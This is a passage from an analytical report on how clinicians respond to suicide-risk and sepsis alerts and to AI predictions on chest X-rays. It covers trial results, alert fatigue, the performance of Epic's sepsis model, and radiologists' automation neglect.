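| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment also documented | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The rate of decisions to screen was about 11 times as high, a very large effect for a change of display. The odds ratio was 17.7 (confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8), which Walsh and colleagues incorrectly describe as an 18-fold higher rate.

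The software recorded a decision to screen when the clinician clicked on it in the window, so it would have missed clinicians with the passive display who asked about suicide without opening the window. In the same clinics a year earlier, with no alert, 8% of comparable visits included a documented assessment. The rate with the passive display was about half that, perhaps because some assessments went uncounted, since a passive icon is unlikely to have caused such a drop. The 8% came from searching the notes for relevant phrases. If the trial counted only assessments that followed a click, the two rates are not comparable, and the pop-up's advantage is somewhat smaller than it looks.

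Of the 121 decisions to screen that clinicians made after a pop-up, 58 had no corresponding assessment in the notes. Some of these clinicians may have asked the patient without recording it. Others may have chosen the most acceptable answer just to close the window, much as Slight's prescribers promised blood tests that they never ordered. With the passive display, 11 of the 12 decisions to screen led to a documented assessment, probably because only clinicians who already meant to ask would open the window.

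The trial was too small to show whether the pop-up prevented suicides or attempts. The records contain no attempts, suicidal thoughts, or related emergency visits or admissions in either group in the 30 days after the visits. This casts doubt on the model's estimates, because its average predicted risk of about 3.4% implies around 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unreported or led to treatment at other hospitals, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Screening cannot explain it either, because about half of the expected attempts were among patients with the passive display, whom clinicians seldom screened. Given that none were recorded, the true rate of recorded attempts is probably below 0.5%. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, had tested the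 model on 77,973 patients and warned that it needs recalibrating for each new setting.

A risk of 0.5% can still justify a few questions, since asking takes little effort and an attempt may be fatal. But the benefit depends on how often asking prevents an attempt. If it prevented one in 20 (an invented figure), clinicians would have to question at least 4,000 such patients to prevent one attempt. They would also raise a stigmatised subject with thousands of people who had come about headaches or tremors and were in no danger.

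The number of interruptions was modest. The model flagged 8% of the clinics' 7,732 visits, and half of those produced a pop-up. Each extra decision to screen took between two and three pop-ups, and each extra documented assessment took five or six. The 71 clinicians saw 289 pop-ups over six months, or about four each, whereas staff in the intensive care units were overriding about 11 drug alerts each per month. Neurologists who had seen about four pop-ups had little chance to grow tired of them, so the 42% figure reflects the response to a fairly new alert.

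### What an interruption buys

An alert that interrupts clinicians makes them respond at the time. This made a large difference in the Vanderbilt trial, and data from prescribing show a similar effect. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while its warnings stopped 54% and its reminders 1%. Part of this difference comes from the alerts' content, because the hospital used stronger alerts for worse errors, whereas the content in the Vanderbilt trial was the same in both groups.

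Making every alert impossible to override would be a mistake as long as so many are wrong. If the intensive care units had blocked all prescriptions that set off an allergy alert, they would have blocked the 40 that auditors found to be justified. Allowing overrides lets prescribers act on information the system lacks, but it also lets them dismiss alerts without thinking. Asking for a reason may slow them down a little. One of the Australian doctors said that it made people at least skim the alert, and another assumed that an alert could not be important if it was easy to dismiss.

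The response rate at Vanderbilt was 42% for a pop-up and 4% for an icon with the same message, so fatigue would have to cut the pop-up's rate by nine-tenths before the two were equal. Even after decades of complaints about drug-interaction alerts, about one prescriber in five still changes the order in response to them. A hospital that looks only at the response to its newest pop-up will therefore nearly always conclude that interrupting clinicians was worthwhile.

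The damage is more likely to appear in how staff respond to other alerts. Junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that allergy and interaction warnings often look alike, and some of the doctors had become suspicious of alerts in general after seeing too many irrelevant ones. If a new pop-up prompts 100 useful responses a year but leads staff to ignore a warning that used to prevent serious poisonings, the hospital is worse off. To detect this, the hospital would have to measure responses to its existing alerts before and after adding the new one.

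Clinicians are most likely to learn to ignore an alert when it keeps returning after they have dealt with it, or when it appears at a time when nobody can act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a pop-up that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It fired if depression was on the patient's problem list, even when the patient had come in for something else, and nurses could not order the assessment from the alert.

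Some repeat alerts are avoidable. Software that holds a patient's prescriptions could suppress warnings about two drugs the patient has already taken together safely. Staff can also correct the data that set off a false alert, but they rarely do. Of the 48 allergy alerts that intensive-care staff had overridden as inaccurate, only one led staff to change the patient's allergy list during the stay, so the next person to order the same drug would probably have had to dismiss the same warning.

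## Sepsis and deterioration alerts on hospital wards

Unlike a drug alert, which appears when the prescriber has just entered an order and has the patient in mind, a sepsis alert may concern someone the clinician last saw six hours ago. No single test can establish whether the alert is right.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* cites estimates of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide in 2017. It also cites a study of septic shock, the most dangerous form, in which 80% of patients treated within the first hour survived and each hour of delay was associated with a 7.6% rise in mortality. Early warning is therefore attractive, and many hospitals now run software that recalculates every patient's risk throughout the day.

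Checking afterwards whether an alert was correct is difficult because the usual definitions of sepsis depend partly on what staff did. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as septic only if his organ function had worsened and staff had both taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a man whose kidneys are failing for another reason, he may count as a case of sepsis and the alert as correct. If a doctor dismisses an alert and the patient never gets antibiotics, he cannot count as a case, so the dismissal will look right even if he had sepsis.

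### Epic's model and the case for ignoring it

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

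An alert therefore raised the chance of sepsis from 6.6% to 12.1%, and the absence of one lowered it only to 5.4%. An alert's likelihood ratio was about 1.9. If the patient then had a reassuring examination with a likelihood ratio of 0.25, as in the invented intensive-care example, the risk would fall to about 3%, below the 6.6% before the alert.

Clinicians also treated most of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis in good time. Only 183 did not get timely antibiotics, or one in 38 of all patients flagged. A doctor therefore had good reason not to start treatment on the basis of an alert alone. Refusing to check on the patient is harder to defend when the risk of sepsis is 12%, but the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations, and reassessing that many patients takes staff away from others. The Michigan figures measure the model's performance, so they don't show how carefully clinicians considered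 its alerts before dismissing them.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives. It would, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at Michigan's. Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients that linked its system to fewer deaths from sepsis. A before-and-after study of 11,512 admissions, apparently the same one, used a threshold of 5, lower than Michigan's, and reported a sensitivity of 86% and a positive predictive value of 34%.

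The two studies' results differ so widely partly because they counted different patients as septic. The before-and-after study used diagnosis codes to identify them. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepts that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but calls a definition based on billing codes imprecise. Later results were closer to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an area under the curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

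The alerts also tended to come late. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so it was partly detecting doctors' existing suspicions of infection. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the model in two county emergency departments and found a median lead time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, up from 7–14% with the first version. When the new model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so one to seven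 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis).

Those percentages count each patient once, but staff receive alerts one at a time. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the rest more accurate. Clinicians therefore have less reason to dismiss most of Epic's alerts than they did in 2021, but they still have good reason to do so if responding would take more than a quick check. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model.

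### Penn's more selective alert

The University of Pennsylvania's health system accepted many missed cases in return for fewer false alarms. Its second early-warning system had a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 98%. *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System* gives it a likelihood ratio of 13, nearly seven times that of the first version of Epic's system at Michigan. The Pennsylvania system's positive predictive value of 29% implies that an alert raised the chance of severe sepsis or septic shock from about 3% to 29%. Three in four cases occurred without an alert, so the absence of one did little to rule out either condition.

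Even this relatively informative alert changed care only slightly. Staff ordered a few more lactate tests and intravenous fluids, and patients who went to intensive care got there sooner, but deaths did not fall significantly. The system's sensitivity was so low that it could not have helped most patients with sepsis, however staff responded.

Penn's researchers have surveyed clinicians about two generations of the system, most recently in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019). Chen summarises the earlier survey as finding that alerts led to action, but that clinicians were sceptical and did not think them beneficial. Both can be true, since a doctor can order a blood test because of an alert, learn nothing new from it and reasonably conclude that the alert didn't help. But she can't see what would have happened to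 her patients without the alerts, so her opinion is weak evidence about whether they prevent deaths.

### How staff answered TREWS

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers two years of use of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. When TREWS flags a patient, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. Clicking it opens a page that shows the reasons for the alert and lets the clinician record whether the patient has sepsis now. Entering an answer is optional, but a doctor or other prescriber entered one for 28,243 of the 31,591 flagged hospital visits (89%), and for 73% within three hours.

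Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated. The published totals are enough to fill in the four-outcome table, though the figures for dismissed alerts are approximate.

| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Records later showed sepsis** | 5,388 | about 2,200 |
| **Records showed no sepsis** | 5,256 | about 15,400 |

According to the records, about one in eight dismissed patients had sepsis, compared with half of the confirmed ones, so the clinicians' answers were informative, though how informative is uncertain. The definition of sepsis relied partly on orders that showed staff suspected an infection, which makes their answers look more accurate than they were. But the answers may also look less accurate than they were, because the question was whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some of the 2,200 may have developed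 it later.

Clinicians confirmed alerts for 5,256 patients whose records did not later support a sepsis diagnosis. This could reflect automation bias, or the patients could have had a suspicious fever that turned out to have another cause. Henry and colleagues had no way of measuring whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics.

A stricter analysis of mistaken dismissals covered 2,463 patients with sepsis who later received a substantial course of antibiotics and whose alerts clinicians had answered within three hours. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). They were more likely to do so if the patient was younger, lacked some of the usual symptoms or was severely ill in general. Without help, doctors are most likely to miss sepsis in patients who lack the usual symptoms, although it is reasonable to doubt an alert about such a patient.

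Clinicians also dismissed more of these alerts in the evening and at night, even after adjustment for how the patients presented. Henry and colleagues suspect that workload is the reason. Clinicians were slower to answer new alerts on units that had received many in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

### Why prompt confirmation can't show that TREWS saved lives

A further study of TREWS covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for presentation and severity, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of about 19%.

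All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared responses to TREWS, not care with and without it. Clinicians' responses also determined which group each patient was in. A doctor who confirms an alert within ten minutes may already have suspected sepsis and been about to treat it. The slower group includes patients whose alerts nobody answered in time, perhaps because the ward was overstretched, and patients whose other illnesses hid the sepsis. Both kinds of patient may be more likely to die for reasons unrelated to the alert. Statistical adjustment can account for what is in the record, but not for how a patient looked or how many others needed the same doctor. If doctors respond fastest to the patients who look worst, the bias could instead make fast responses look less effective than they are.

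The figures for antibiotics have a similar weakness. Clinicians who promptly confirmed an alert ordered antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner than those who dismissed it or did not answer it in time. But doctors will naturally order antibiotics sooner when they have just recorded that a patient has sepsis than when they have ruled it out.

To find out whether TREWS saves lives, researchers would have to hide its alerts for a random group of patients, as the heart-rate trial did with premature babies' scores. Henry, her colleague Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, the company that licenses the technology.

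### "It can't help you with what it can't see"

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a community hospital. Physicians said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with the system. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Others said an alert might make them think of another diagnosis but denied that it swayed them.

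Doctors are responsible for their diagnoses, so it matters to them whether they or the alert made the diagnosis, but the two are hard to separate in practice. If an alert sends a doctor to a patient she would not otherwise have visited, and she finds sepsis, she made the diagnosis, but the alert led her to it. Interviews at Duke University Hospital suggest that an alert can affect care even when doctors don't trust it. Physicians there who did not trust the output of a system called Sepsis Watch still reported watching the patient more closely (Sandhu, 2020).

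Some of those interviewed about TREWS worried that clinicians would defer to it too readily. One said that many people would "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do" and had seen it happen. Several feared that regulators might use such systems to standardise treatment, even when the clinician at the bedside disagreed.

Clinicians suggested that evidence from trials would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, as would dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis. Hospitals could give doctors that experience by telling them what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed. This feedback should include patients who stayed well, because a doctor who hears only about missed cases would overrate the system.

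### CONCERN and the worried nurse

Most deterioration systems rely on measurements such as blood pressure. CONCERN, which two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system introduced in 2020, relies instead on how nurses keep records. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take vital signs more often, add more comments and use certain words. The software estimates the patient's risk from these patterns and shows it as a green, yellow or red circle.

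Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers who had worked with CONCERN for between one and six months. They trusted it more when its colour matched their own impression of the patient and less when it did not. One nurse said she would trust it less if the circle was green when she was worried about a patient. If staff trust the tool only when it agrees with them, as the Dutch nurses did with their violence score, it cannot correct their judgement.

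Agreement between a nurse and the alert is less informative with CONCERN than with other systems, because a worried nurse takes extra readings, and those readings help to turn the circle red. If she takes the red circle as confirmation, she is counting her own worry twice. One nurse said that she could use a red score as evidence when asking for intervention. A doctor who has not seen the patient can learn from the circle that a nurse is probably worried, but he should not treat it as a second opinion supporting hers.

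Some nurses had changed how they kept records, or said they would, so that the score would match their view of the patient. This could make the score less accurate, because the model was trained on records from nurses who were not trying to influence it. The signal can also mislead when nobody is trying to change it. One physician recalled a patient whose circle was yellow only because staff had a lot to document for other reasons, but he did not mind because it had prompted him to check.

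Some clinicians lost trust when the colour seemed wrong, but those who treated it as one piece of information among many accepted occasional errors. The Virginia staff came to treat the babies' heart-rate score in much the same way. However, the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may have softened their criticism.

### Do explanations make alerts acceptable?

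Clinicians who used CONCERN wanted to know which observation had turned a circle yellow or red. Often there was no such observation, because the model combines many small signals. TREWS users, by contrast, did not think understanding the calculation in a particular case would change their decision. Some wrongly believed TREWS only checked whether readings had crossed fixed limits, but still used it.

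The difference may come from what staff could check. TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so a doctor could examine the patient for the problem. A yellow circle that depends on how often colleagues took readings gives a nurse nothing comparable to look for at the bedside.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units the records of two real patients whose deterioration a model had correctly predicted. Two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind each prediction, and their lists differed. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had set off the hospital's ordinary alarm at the top of its list, while the second left it out.

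The clinicians were not much troubled by the conflict, provided the prediction was accurate. One nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong. Six of the 14 clinicians said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. The clinicians thought explanations would be most useful to junior staff, in complicated cases and while a tool was still new. Twelve said they trusted a tool more when it fitted their own reasoning.

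The clinicians were giving opinions about a prototype, and none of them had used an AI-driven alert at work. Every prediction they saw was correct, so they could overlook a poor explanation without being misled. On a ward, a poor explanation might be the only clue that an alert is false. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased trust in a model even when that trust was unwarranted. Experiments that include wrong advice are needed to test whether explanations help clinicians catch it.

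Clinicians can partly agree with treatment advice more easily than with an alert. Sivaraman and colleagues found that intensive-care clinicians might ignore such advice, rely on it, consider it or negotiate with it. Those who negotiate may accept one part of a recommendation and change another. A system that records only acceptance or rejection will misdescribe that response.

### What went with use

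TREWS's high response rate shows that an alert can get clinicians to respond without interrupting them or requiring an answer. Vanderbilt's neurologists seldom responded to the passive display about suicide risk, but responding meant raising a subject outside their usual work. Recognising sepsis is already part of a hospital doctor's job, and entering an opinion in TREWS takes less effort than a conversation about suicide.

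Several other features may have contributed:

- **Timing.** Because TREWS waited for signs that staff could verify, it gave up some advance warning in return for credibility. Henry and Kornfield's team think that alerts which come too early to verify may lead clinicians to reject them and lose trust.
- **Who receives the alert.** At Johns Hopkins, nurses could screen an alert and pass it on to a prescriber. Emergency staff were 22% more likely than ward staff to answer promptly, and so were clinicians who had recently used the system compared with those who had not.
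- **Local accuracy.** Before switching TREWS on, the developers used each hospital's past data to choose a threshold that would catch 80% of cases. Epic's second version shows why this matters. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37.

Johns Hopkins introduced all of these together, along with teaching sessions and local clinicians who promoted the system, so its results can't show which of them mattered. The wider literature doesn't help much either. A rapid review by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, found 36 before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts that had no separate comparison group.

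Only some of these choices have been tested in randomised trials. Vanderbilt's trial isolated the effect of interrupting the clinician, though for suicide risk rather than sepsis. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised evaluation of a sepsis alert aimed at both prescribers and pharmacists in an emergency department, but comparing such an alert with no alert cannot show whether including the pharmacists made a difference. CONCERN's developers randomised whole hospital units, and clinicians saw its predictions only for patients on the selected units. Such a cluster-randomised trial can show whether patients do better where staff have the system, but it tests the colours, dashboard and training together. It can't show whether staff were right to trust the circle more when it agreed with them.

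Hospitals could learn more about the effects of these systems by introducing them ward by ward in a random order. They could then compare deaths on wards that already have the system with deaths in the same month on wards that don't have it yet. Johns Hopkins instead switched TREWS on at its five hospitals on five different dates between April 2018 and May 2019.

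## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI

Radiologists can read the same image with and without an AI's advice, which lets researchers measure how far the advice changes their assessments. This is easier than with sepsis alerts, where researchers rarely know what a clinician would have concluded without the alert. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 227 professional radiologists. By the researchers' main measure, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their assessments towards its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate.

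### The experiment

The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. For each possible condition, radiologists set a slider to the probability that the patient had it. Unless they had ruled the condition out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental setup, they also saw the clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither.

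The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each condition from the image alone. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI did not use, so it was private information in the sense used here. The history can greatly affect the diagnosis. A white patch on the lung is probably pus if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

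Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 60 patients each, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, each read 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier reading. The remaining 35 each read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. Because the last two groups read the same X-rays more than once, their readings show how a radiologist's judgement of an image changed between conditions.

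Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients whose X-rays looked suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to read every case with the patient's history, and counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch of lung filled with something other than air) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

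### More information, no more accuracy

The AI had an area under the curve of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's probability reached 0.88, so the radiologists had some information that the AI lacked, though not much. The table shows the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's verdict, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. The figures in the last three rows are the published baseline plus the published effects.

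| What the radiologist saw | Average distance from the panel |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 |
| X-ray and AI | 0.229 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 |
| X-ray, history and AI | 0.221 |

The history reduced the distance by 4%, a small but statistically significant gain. The AI's predictions made no significant difference, and the margin of error allows for an improvement of at most about 2%. Across all conditions, the radiologists' recommendations agreed with the panel 73% of the time.

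The radiologists did take the AI into account, and their own probabilities were 18% closer to its predictions when these were on the screen. Lack of effort does not explain the result. Offering a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the participants agreed with the panel about as often as the radiologists who had originally read these X-rays at Stanford.

On average, the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a probability close to zero, and less accurate when it gave one in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it harmed the accuracy of those who had been confident, correctly in most cases, that a condition was absent. Radiologists who used the predictions properly would not have become less accurate, because they could have ignored uninformative ones.

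### How an ideal reader would combine the two

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio then becomes simple addition. The ideal reader takes three steps:

1. She converts her own probability, based on the X-ray and any history, into log-odds.
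2. She works out how much more often the AI would give this prediction for patients who have the condition than for patients who do not, counting only patients whose cases look the same to her as this one. That restriction corrects for overlap, since she and the AI have both looked at the same image.
3. She adds the logarithm of that ratio to her own log-odds.

The researchers' model of a real radiologist allows her to give each part the wrong weight:

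final log-odds = d × (her own log-odds) + b × (log of the AI's likelihood ratio)

For the ideal reader, b and d are both 1. In automation neglect, b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight compared with her own. (Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when b is larger than d, a narrower meaning than this report uses elsewhere.) They call the other departure signal dependence neglect. This is a mistake in the second step, where the radiologist works out the AI's likelihood ratio across all patients, as if the AI had examined separate evidence.

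In a hypothetical case, about 15% of patients have the condition, as in the experiment. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates the probability at 30% (odds of 0.43, log-odds of −0.85). The AI's estimate is 25%.

The AI's figure of 25% can be evidence against the condition even though it is higher than the radiologist's initial 15%. Across all patients, and if the AI's probabilities are accurate, the figure is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of (0.25 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85), or 1.89. But the radiologist has already raised her estimate from 15% to 30% because of the shadow, and the AI would usually give patients with both the shadow and the condition a figure above 25%. If, among patients she puts at 30%, a figure of 25% is only 0.8 times as common in those with the condition as in those without it, the AI's prediction is weak evidence against the condition.

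The table shows where she ends up with each mistake, using the experiment's estimate of 0.26 for b and, for simplicity, 1 for d.

| Reader | Added to her log-odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −0.22 | 26% |
| Automation neglect only | −0.06 | 29% |
| Overlap ignored only | +0.64 | 45% |
| Both mistakes | +0.17 | 34% |

Automation neglect alone moves the radiologist's estimate toward the right answer, but not far enough, while ignoring the overlap moves it away. With both mistakes, she ends at 34%, further from the right answer than if she had never seen the AI's figure.

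This can change her decision. The radiologists' recommendations implied that they typically thought a false alarm half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which by the threshold rule means following up when the probability is above a third. Alone, at 30%, she would not have ordered a follow-up, and neither would the ideal reader. After seeing the AI's figure, she orders one that the patient probably doesn't need. In this example, automation neglect partly protects her. If a trainer persuaded her to give the AI full weight but she still ignored the overlap, her estimate would be 45%.

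### How firm the diagnosis is

Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. To work out what an ideal reader would have concluded, they trained a separate program to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. Of the three models of the radiologists' behaviour they compared, the one that combined automation neglect with ignored overlap fitted best.

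The pattern of gains and losses supports this. If a radiologist's only mistake is to give the AI too little weight, any decision she changes is one the ideal reader would also have changed, so seeing the AI cannot make her decisions worse. Giving the AI too little weight therefore cannot alone explain the losses. In the 22.5% of readings where ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist the wrong way, as in the example, seeing the AI's prediction increased the distance from the panel by 0.042.

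Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI's figure was close to zero. This contradicts a simpler explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists are reluctant to rule anything out and so report the higher of their own probability and the AI's.

The evidence that the radiologists ignored the overlap is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. People often misuse a probability scale, for instance by setting the slider at 30% for findings that are present 15% of the time. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for this, the best-fitting model still ignored the overlap, but b became 0.60 and d became 0.64. With this correction, the radiologists appear to have given the AI nearly the same relative weight as their own reading, and too little weight to both. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.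 However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgement, a hospital could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction.

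When the AI's probability is close to zero, seeing it helps radiologists, but they still do worse than the AI alone and take no less time. When its probability is in the middle of the range, radiologists do better than the AI, and better still if they don't see its figure. Joint reading is therefore the best choice in few cases.

The best division of cases between radiologists and AI also depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis, since a radiologist's reading costs about $10. For airspace opacity, the AI should handle nearly all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even when it costs far more, radiologists should read only about 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. By this estimate, the most accurate division makes fewer errors than radiologists working alone and saves $4.90 per case. If radiologists combined the evidence like the ideal reader, having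 them read with the AI's prediction would be the best choice far more often.

The case for putting this into practice is weaker because the calculation covers only one condition at a time. An X-ray that the AI clears of airspace opacity may still show a broken rib, so a hospital saves the radiologist's time only if the AI can clear the whole image.

The AI's lead over radiologists also depends on using the panel's verdict as the standard. When the researchers replaced that verdict with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI fell from the 78th percentile of radiologists to between the 43rd and the 48th. The participants may be a worse standard than five chest specialists, but a hospital would want to know which standard is more accurate before letting software read X-rays alone. The new measures also showed no benefit from joint reading, since the AI's predictions made radiologists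 slightly less accurate.

Dividing cases could also change how radiologists behave. If they know they receive only the cases that were difficult for the AI, they may look at each one with more suspicion. Agarwal and colleagues leave this to later research.

Experience might also improve joint reading. The participants had seen 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, but they did not have months of practice with the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped checking it, and the rejection rate does not show which. Deaths did not change, which is mildly reassuring.

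Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, later argued for separate roles for AI and radiologists in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, which the Radiological Society of North America announced in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, they propose three arrangements. The AI could gather the patient's background from the records before the radiologist reads the image, it could draft the report afterwards, or the hospital could send routine cases to the AI and difficult ones to radiologists. Only the last resembles what Rajpurkar and his colleagues calculated in the experiment. The other two avoid the overlap problem differently, by giving the AI a task other than reading the same image.

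Rajpurkar also told Radiology Today that the evidence on these biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that systems which look for many conditions at once "might completely change this equation". His company has built such a system, so he has an interest in the answer, but the caution is fair. Ignoring a better AI would be a bigger mistake, though the improvement would not by itself lead radiologists to allow for overlap.

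### The same advice under two labels

Radiologists might have handled a colleague's second opinion just as badly, so these findings don't show that they mistrusted the predictions because a machine made them. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of the source by giving physicians identical advice labelled as coming from different sources. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who were less expert at reading X-rays.

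Each physician diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, six of them correct and two wrong but plausible. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both as having a record comparable to that of experts in the field.

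| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the advice (1 to 7) | About half a point lower with the AI label | No significant difference |
| Accuracy of the final diagnosis | No significant difference between labels | No significant difference between labels |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |

The radiologists showed algorithm aversion in their ratings but no detectable aversion in their diagnoses. From the ratings alone, a hospital would have expected them to reject the AI's advice more often than a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the radiologists rated the AI as they thought they were expected to. The study could also have missed a moderate effect on accuracy because each participant read only eight cases.

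Whether the advice was right mattered much more. Radiologists were about 40% more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38%. By the figures in the table, radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about half the time. They did so even when the advice seemed to come from a person, so automation bias may not explain the errors. The harm done by the advice is hard to estimate because nobody read the cases without any. Some of the X-rays were chosen to exploit known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart, and unaided radiologists would have missed some of these findings too.

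Differences between the tasks may explain why the results seem to conflict with automation neglect. Agarwal's radiologists set a probability, so they could move part of the way towards the AI's assessment. Gaube's physicians received a named diagnosis with supporting findings and had to agree or disagree. Gaube and colleagues think this may have led the physicians to look for features that fitted the advice. They suggest, but did not test, giving advice only on request so that physicians form their own view first.

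### Differences between radiologists

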